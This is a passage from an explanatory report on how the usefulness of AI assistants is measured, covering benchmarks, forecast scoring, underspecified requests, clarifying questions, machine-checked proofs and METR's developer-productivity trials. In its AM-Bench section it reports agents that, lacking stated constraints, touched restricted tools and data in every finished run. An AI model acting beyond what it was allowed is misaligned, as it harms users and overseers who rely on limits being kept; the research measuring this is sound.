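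These benchmarks may not measure results at all. No client pays for the agent's floor plan or builds anything from it. Evaluators imagine what a client would accept, or experts say which piece of work they prefer. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that takes time to show its effects, such as improving a website's position in search results, because evaluators couldn't judge it immediately. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the experts are encouraged to think like paying customers instead of reacting to superficial features.

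Mazeika and colleagues reply that they train evaluators to take a client's perspective, require written reasons and compare the agent's work with work that a client accepted. These precautions make the verdicts much more informative than a quick thumbs-up. A real client's decision about an advertisement or a logo would also be a judgement. But a floor plan that satisfies an evaluator can still cause problems during construction, and it would count as a success in the automation rate.

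### Trials with real work

A randomised trial can measure what happens when people use an assistant in their ordinary work. Researchers randomly decide which tasks people do with the assistant and which without, then compare the time taken or the number of errors. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the tasks done with the assistant are systematically easier. The measured time can also include writing instructions, checking the output and fixing mistakes, which benchmarks of agents working alone leave out. METR, an independent evaluator, used this design in a trial with experienced programmers, which a later section covers.

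Trials need many tasks because some jobs take far longer than others. Suppose a typical task takes anywhere from about a third of the median time to nearly three times as long (a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of the time). To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in time, using the conventional threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly

16 × (1 ÷ ln 1.2)² ≈ 480 tasks

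with the assistant and another 480 without it. If tasks average an hour, that is almost 1,000 hours of work. Researchers can reduce the number by estimating in advance how long each task should take and allowing for this in the analysis.

A trial's results may also be out of date by the time it finishes. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, so a trial of that length could end up measuring an assistant that few people still use.

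### Forecasts that events settle

With forecasts, nobody has to judge the quality of the work. The assistant gives the probability of an event, and the evaluator waits to see whether it happens. A common way to score the answer is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − result)²

The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

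This rule makes false confidence costly. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score they should expect is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the squared difference between the probability they state and the one they believe, plus a term that doesn't depend on what they state. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 if they say so, and 0.33 if they say 90% to sound more authoritative.

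ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, judges AI models by how well they forecast events. Its questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data such as share prices, and cover only events that haven't happened yet. In the first published results, experienced human forecasters beat the best model, though today's models are much more capable.

Asking about the future also prevents models from looking up the answers or remembering them from training. Both can be a problem for other benchmarks as they age. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks treat a period that has already passed as the future. One task is to write an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier for a model that can read about what happened.

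Forecasts are easy to collect, but evaluators have to wait for the outcome, which takes a week for next week's share prices and may take years for an election. They also need many questions, because a single event can't show whether 80% was a sensible forecast. And most requests don't ask for a prediction. No later event will settle whether a condolence letter was well written, and skill at forecasting may not carry over to other work, such as architecture.

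## The case for stating the desired output first

A specification exists before the work starts, so it can guide the assistant as well as help people judge the output. Outcome measures can show that a job went wrong, but like impressions, they come too late to change the work.

An assistant can't deliberately meet a requirement that nobody gave it. It may guess correctly when most people want the same thing, but an unusual need may not be apparent from the request. A user who hasn't decided what would count as success also has little reason to reject anything. Suppose a sales manager asks for "a report on our competitors" and receives ten well-written pages that look fine but leave out two of the four firms that outbid the company. The omission would have been obvious if the manager had first written down "current prices at the four firms that outbid us".

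Specifications also make failures easier to diagnose. When an assistant responds badly to a vague request, it is hard to tell whether the assistant or the request was at fault.

### Rewriting a vague request

Take an invented request: "Summarise last quarter's customer complaints." The user could add five things to it.

| Part | Added text | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The operations manager will use this to choose two problems to fix. | A description of customers' general mood |
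| Inputs | Use the 412 complaints in the July–September file and nothing else. | Older complaints, or guesses about what customers usually dislike |
| Required content | List the five most common causes, with a count and one quotation for each. | Phrases such as "many customers mentioned delivery" |
| Limits | One page. No customer names. Don't contact anyone or change the file. | Privacy breaches and unwanted emails |
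| Acceptance check | Give each complaint one main cause. The five counts plus "other" must add up to 412, and every quotation must appear word for word in the file. | Skipped complaints, double counting and invented quotations |

To write the acceptance check, the user has to make a decision that was hidden in the vague request. Some customers complain about both a late delivery and a damaged box, and the user must choose whether to count each of these customers once or twice.

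The summary could pass every check and still put complaints under the wrong causes. To guard against this, the user could reread 20 complaints chosen at random. If the assistant had misfiled 10% of all the complaints, the chance of finding at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

### How often something is missing

People often discover what they left out of a question when they read the answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues asked three junior researchers to use a deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a report with citations. Over two weeks, the junior researchers asked it questions from their own work and rewrote any question whose answer disappointed them. Of 203 rewritten questions, 176 added information. Of these, 45% added a limit such as a period or population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added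 a preference about the answer. The study had only three participants and counted only questions that failed the first time, so it can't show how often requests in general are underspecified.

Even the questions researchers use to test models can omit details needed to answer them. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify 3,824 questions from four common datasets. The model marked 16% of TriviaQA questions and 53% of FRAMES questions as underspecified. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. GPT-4o lost credit for answering Leicester City because the dataset's answer is Manchester City.

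The classifier agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time, so these shares are rough. Even if every TriviaQA question were clear, wrongly flagging one in six would produce the figure for that dataset. The FRAMES figure is harder to attribute to such errors.

The researchers then had language models rewrite the flagged questions. GPT-4o's score on the Natural Questions dataset rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on TriviaQA fell slightly. The rewriting models had access to the correct answers and may have added hints, so the gains are best read as an upper limit. Still, some errors that seem to show a gap in a model's knowledge are probably caused by how the question is worded. A later section covers similar flaws in programming benchmarks.

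### Taking details away

Researchers can measure how much missing information harms an assistant's output by removing details from a complete request and grading the new output against the original requirements. Wen and colleagues did this with 886 research questions from three benchmarks. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools wrote the reports, and another model graded them.

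When all the important details were removed from the questions, scores fell by 60–65% on ResearchQA, 26–53% on ScholarQA-Bench and 40–45% on DeepResearch Bench. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

A user who checked the citations would not have noticed this, because they supported the reports' claims about as well as before. The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

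Few users would leave out every important detail, so these losses are probably larger than usual. Removing only a limit or a technical term generally caused smaller losses, and removing only a preference often made no significant difference. In one case, replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" coincided with a rise from 0.59 to 0.84. A missing detail does harm only when the assistant fills the gap with something the user didn't want.

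A much larger effect comes from Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B on mathematics, medicine and programming, and found that full prompts beat underspecified ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points. The results for GPT-4.1-mini show why the top of this range is misleading:

| Task | Right, full prompt | Right, details missing | Declined, details missing | Wrong, details missing |
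|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 1.1% | 94.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MMLU) | 94.1% | 24.8% | 57.4% | 17.8% |
| Medical questions (MediQ) | 98.6% | 87.7% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 77.0% | 33.9% | 0% | 66.1% |

The 95.3-point gap comes from school mathematics, where the model almost always declined to answer. That was the right response to a problem with a number missing. The programming result is more worrying even though the gap is smaller, because the model never declined and two-thirds of its programs were wrong.

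Trying to raise accuracy without supplying the missing facts made matters worse. Richter and colleagues used an automatic tool to improve the general instructions that accompanied each problem. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini then declined to answer only 15.8% of the time, but its wrong answers rose from about 4% to 83%. Accuracy barely changed, ending at 1.2%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the increase in wrong answers.

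### Goals, context and prohibitions

Missing details have different effects on agents that can act. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 command-line tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Context includes which files to use, and constraints include which data the agent must leave alone.

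The researchers tested five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families, each in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with tools and keep track of its work. They made three attempts at each test, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the original task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any it had never seen.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded |
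|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Agents without a clear goal often failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing instead, agents finished as often as usual, but every one that finished had broken a rule. A user who looked only at the finished work could easily be satisfied with it.

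The zero partly results from the study's design. The researchers deliberately gave agents access to restricted tools and data, which made rules easy to break, whereas many unstated rules never become relevant in ordinary work. In some of the unfinished runs, the agent had also sensibly stopped to ask a question, and nobody replied.

The two GPT-5.6 models led when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average across the six vaguer versions. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. A buyer who writes short, vague requests could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on a benchmark of carefully specified tasks.

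### Why gaps go unnoticed

Assistants seldom warn users about gaps in their requests. When Wen and colleagues removed all the important details, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's question and more on words that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found. This suggests that the models filled the gaps with whatever their training had made likely.

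One way to detect a vague request is to give it to a model several times and see whether the answers differ. If the request has two reasonable readings, some answers should follow one and some the other. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this idea in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B. They generated up to ten programs for each task and ran them on the same inputs. If all the outputs matched, the model had used a single reading.

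Vague descriptions made the programs vary more on average. But for 23–55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with 10–11% for the original descriptions. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes text and numbers. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest whole number, so the agreement between its answers made a wrong reading look reliable.

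More samples help a little. If a model follows a different reading in a share *s* of its attempts, the chance that *k* attempts all miss that reading is

(1 − s)^k

If 10% of a model's attempts follow the other reading of a task, ten attempts will miss that reading 35% of the time. Detecting a reading that appears in only 1% of attempts, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 attempts. The researchers estimate that this would raise the cost of running Claude on all 378 MBPP tasks from $13 to over $391. Even then, more attempts can't reveal a reading that the model never produces.

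An easier remedy is to include an example of the desired output. Ambiguous wording cut Claude's first-attempt success by 35.7 points on MBPP, but by only 5.0 points on HumanEval and 2.3 on LiveCodeBench, where the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. Other differences between the benchmarks may explain some of this gap, but an example can clarify details that the user didn't think to state.

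### Asking instead of specifying

Full specifications take time to write, and people may not know which details matter. As a compromise, the assistant can identify the gaps and ask the user clarifying questions about them.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much asking questions helps when a request is missing information. They removed information from 250 reports of software problems and let different models ask questions before a separate coding agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete report. The agent succeeded less often without the missing information, and the last column below gives the share of that loss that the questions recovered.

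| Who asked | Average questions | Problems solved | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| Clariti, trained to ask useful questions | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
| Nobody, complete report | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

Clariti asked two fewer questions on average than GPT-5 and led it by three problems, though that lead could easily be chance. GPT-5 Nano asked as many questions as GPT-5 but recovered about half as much.

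Part of the difference is whether users can answer the questions. Most people can copy out an error message, but few can describe the order in which a program's internal components run. When the researchers trained Clariti without the reward for answerable questions, it still asked 2.5 questions per problem, but the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than with no questions. Across the models' question sets, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that users could answer fell.

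Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found similar limits on longer jobs. They removed one or two details from tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user. They used 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, chosen because Claude Opus 4.5 could already do them, and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Opus succeeded on all of the original tasks, but on only 47% with details missing. Asking raised this to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Sonnet in 73%.

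The researchers also told Sonnet how busy the user was, and the results show roughly when extra questions stop being worthwhile. Over 300 runs, Sonnet asked 124 questions when the user was a busy executive, and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points compared with not asking. With no information about the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the user was ready to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 only 0.03.

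Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. In a simple version of this rule, a question is worth asking if

chance that the answer prevents a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a misunderstanding would waste an hour and a question takes three minutes of the user's time. The question is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the misunderstanding. If the user could correct the mistake in one minute, it would be better not to ask.

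### What questions fail to recover

An assistant can ask only about gaps it detects. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its sample programs disagreed, so it asked nothing when all the programs shared the same mistake. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised success from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% the model achieved with the original descriptions.

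A checklist can help models ask for missing information. Richter and colleagues gave models a list of what a good request for a given kind of task should contain, such as whether a program may reorder a list. After up to ten rounds of questions, success rose by about 33 points on incomplete programming tasks and 14 points on school mathematics. The gain in mathematics is small compared with the 95 points by which missing information had lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate.

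Agents are especially unlikely to make up for missing prohibitions by asking questions. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as it did with complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent without a goal has an obvious reason to ask for one, but an agent that doesn't know a folder is off limits can open it without asking. Users therefore have more reason to state prohibitions in advance than to anticipate every other question.

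All these estimates assume that the user knows the answers. The simulated users worked from existing specifications, and the AM-Bench estimate assumes that asking questions restores all the missing information. Real users may answer "I'm not sure", or change their criteria after seeing a draft, which a later section covers. Questions can recover information the user has, but they may not help someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

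### Machine-checked proof

For some software, a specification can be so exact that nobody needs to judge whether the work meets it. A *formal specification* states a property in mathematical language. Somebody then writes a proof that the software has this property for every permitted input, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. The checker rejects a faulty proof even if a person would find it persuasive.

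Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. These run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), which is too much for any human to read, but a proof checker can check them all.

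The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are about 10^241 inputs of 100 bytes alone. The project turned these tests into statements about all inputs under 64 megabytes. As EconoTimes explains in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the tested programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

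But a program can finish normally and give the wrong answer. A library for reading dates that always returned 1 January 1970 could still satisfy a no-crash specification. To rule this out, the specification would also have to state what the library should return. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that zlib, the data-compression code in the Linux kernel, follows a published standard. This was possible because people had already written down what the code should do.

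A proof also depends on software and assumptions that it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes tests of a version of zlib verified with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's supporting software, which the proof of zlib didn't cover. Anthropic's project avoided some of this risk by working on compiled code, which is what a processor runs, but its proofs still rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.

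Even the invented login fix could be proven to meet a specification that requires only that nobody sign in with an empty or missing password. It would still lock out the staff who have no password.

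## Do people know whether an assistant saved them time?

A programmer who finishes a task in 40 minutes with an assistant's help can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Their estimate of the time saved is therefore an impression, even if they give it as an exact percentage. Researchers can check such estimates with a randomised trial.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, which METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

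Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Listing the tasks first prevents a common problem with counting lines of code or finished tasks. AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several, and both would look like extra productivity.

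The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They recorded how long each took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
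| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, but they needed about 119. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, so someone who spent 119 minutes on the task would have thought it would take about 149 without AI.

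The simple averages show an even larger slowdown, of 34%. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for difficulty:

ln(time) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + d × ln(forecast time without AI) + error

The change in time is e^b − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a b of about 0.17. The forecasts are useful here because the developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, even though they misjudged the difference AI would make. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

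The developers also reported the recorded times themselves, so those could have been impressions too. Becker and colleagues checked them against recordings of the developers' screens. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own times. The developers could track the time they spent but couldn't judge how long the same work would have taken under other conditions.

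### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and complex. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code was still needed for older data. It was also unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and starting again alone.

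The remaining explanation is the developers' optimism. They could stop using AI at any time, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have avoided losing more time. Because they thought it was helping, they may have kept using it on tasks where it wasn't.

The recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen, as a share of the total. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

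The trial shows how early-2025 tools affected 16 people working on code they knew well, and the interval allows for a slowdown of only 2%. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also expected better models to help even these developers. The trial therefore can't show whether today's agents slow anyone down. The mistaken beliefs are harder to blame on old tools, because whichever model people use, they still have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

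### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust its design. It included 10 developers from the original trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results in METR (2026) are more favourable to AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
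|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. This is easy to misread because METR's post reports a "speedup of -18%" for returning developers, which sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for these developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

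Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But the change since the original trial is probably too large to be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale, the results for the original and returning developers differ by 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the two errors are independent. Better tools are one likely reason, but the 10 people who came back, or the tasks they chose, may also have differed from those in the original trial.

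METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helped. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users were less likely to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

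Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, for an overall saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that benefit most from the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is only 17%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks in the trial.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

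Recording the time also became harder, because developers had begun to run several agents at once. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does another job during the 50 minutes it runs. The task takes an hour by the clock but 10 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the saving is either zero or 83%, depending on which time the developer records.

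### Whether trials miss the largest gains

The original trial probably had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also submitted neater tasks because large, open-ended ones were harder to describe in the form the study needed, even though AI might have helped more with those. METR also asked developers to split any task longer than two hours.

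The developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which is a good reason to doubt that trials capture everything AI can do for a programmer. It is weaker evidence that the missing gains are huge, because such expectations were wrong by 43 percentage points on average in the original trial. A programmer could hardly be mistaken that AI saved time if it cut a task from 20 hours to 2, but those hours were also estimates.

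METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (gives it further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

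Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they cared about. But the result covers only one task. It also compares two models with each other, so it can't show how much time either saved compared with working without AI, which is what people usually mean by time saved.

### Speed and value

Surveys avoid the difficulties of a trial, since nobody has to work without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower answers when asked about the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

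These answers can differ even if everyone is right, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document or a code change takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer makes eight in the four hours set aside for coding.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed gain |
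|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix: 4 documents, 4 code changes | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New mix: 4 documents, 8 code changes | 12 | 8 | 50% |

An engineer who looks back on a day with AI naturally thinks of the new mix of tasks and could truthfully report a gain of 50%, but the gain in value is between 33% and 50%. It is less than 50% because without AI they wouldn't have spent 12 hours on those tasks; they would have made fewer code changes, presumably leaving out the least useful ones. The engineer could also choose to do more of the work that AI had sped up, which makes the gain larger than 33%.

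To find an exact figure, METR assumes that the value of a day's work is

value = √(documents × code changes)

The value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%. In a more extreme example, code changes take five hours without AI and one hour with it. With AI, the engineer does the new tasks three times as fast, but the value of the work rises only by a factor of 2.2, and the engineer would do the old tasks only 1.7 times as fast.

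METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that would once have taken days but adds little to the project. The time saved looks enormous, but the researcher would never have built the display without AI.

The ordering in these examples depends on people knowing which tasks AI speeds up. If they are as mistaken as the developers in the original trial, they may shift their time to the wrong tasks, and AI could then add less value than one would estimate from its effect on the old tasks.

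### How far to trust the survey

The difference between speed and value can explain why respondents gave two different numbers, but it doesn't show whether either number is right. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its trial. The trial covered different people and a narrow kind of work, so the survey answer could still be correct. The only study METR knows of that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure is its own original trial.

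Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more willing to answer. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers but didn't. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overreacted to it. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

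METR also tried to estimate time savings from records of real work. A researcher analyzed 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven METR staff in January 2026. The researcher estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which that person typed at least one message. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the estimated time spent.

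This method uses logs instead of opinions, but its main figure still depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without the assistant. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. When the researcher compared the model's guesses with 34 human estimates, most of the guesses were higher. The count of active periods would also miss ten minutes that someone spent reading the agent's code without typing. Several staff members estimated their own savings at the end of the day, and each estimate was below the figure calculated from the transcripts.

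Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, also inflate the ratio. In one person's sample of eight pieces of work, they made up about half of the estimated time without AI. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes at four times the usual speed for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

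In the transcripts, the person with the highest ratio kept at least 2.3 agents running on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the other six. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time, an effect the original trial was poorly suited to measure. But with seven people, it is hard to separate this effect from other differences between them, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

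Even when an assistant saves a programmer time, it can take up more of a colleague's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. After firms adopted agents, reviewing code took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer who reports only their own hours would leave out this extra work, and METR's trials would too, because they timed the developers but not the people who reviewed their code.

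### Everyday tasks

People misjudge AI's effect on much simpler work too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people in the United States. The studies used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Each kind of task had an easy and a harder version. The assistant was GPT-4o, in a chat window beside the task.

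In one study, 600 people predicted how much time and effort a set of tasks would take. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,001 people, including 307 who took part in both groups, to do the tasks alone or with AI, and timed them.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
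| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort (7-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but using AI took twice as long as they expected. The overall measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On the easy versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower. If easy and harder versions were about equally common, AI saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones, so it seemed to help when there was enough work to do.

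Much of the lost time went on prompting. People spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt, more than half of the total time, even though they copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions. GPT-4o is an old model, but a better one couldn't have eliminated the time spent prompting, though that time matters less on longer tasks.

The optimism was specific to AI. When people imagined getting help from another, highly intelligent participant, they predicted that it would cut their time only from 94 to 83 seconds.

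These are mistaken forecasts, and the comparison uses group averages rather than matching each person's forecast with their own time. In METR's original trial, by contrast, the same developers were still wrong after weeks of experience. Another study by Yu and colleagues suggests that a little experience doesn't help. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while people who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The AI group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Habit may explain part of this, since people made the choice immediately after the first two tasks.

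### Better work that feels less helpful

Users can also misjudge an assistant in the other direction. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half of them used a version that wrote nothing until they had said who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how much it should cover, and had chosen how to break up the task. The others used an ordinary chat window.

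| First brief | Ordinary chat | With questions about goals and structure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Mental load (1–10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |

The people who answered the questions wrote better briefs, but they felt less in control and rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. A company choosing between the two versions by helpfulness ratings would probably have dropped the one that led to better work.

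The measured improvement in quality depended on who marked the briefs. The researchers removed the formatting from all the briefs and had a language model score them from 1 to 4, which gave a difference of only 0.09 points. Human raters marked a sample with the formatting intact and found a difference of 0.44. Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect neater formatting. The study also wasn't preregistered.

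The low ratings may have been reasonable, since the questions added more than 11 minutes to a 16-minute job and someone in a hurry could prefer a slightly worse brief. But these users couldn't see the brief they would have written without the questions, so they noticed the extra work more easily than the benefit. Some of the benefit also came later, when everyone used the ordinary chat to write a second brief. The people who had answered the questions the first time gave the AI clearer instructions and again wrote slightly better briefs, in about the same time as the others.

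### Ease instead of speed

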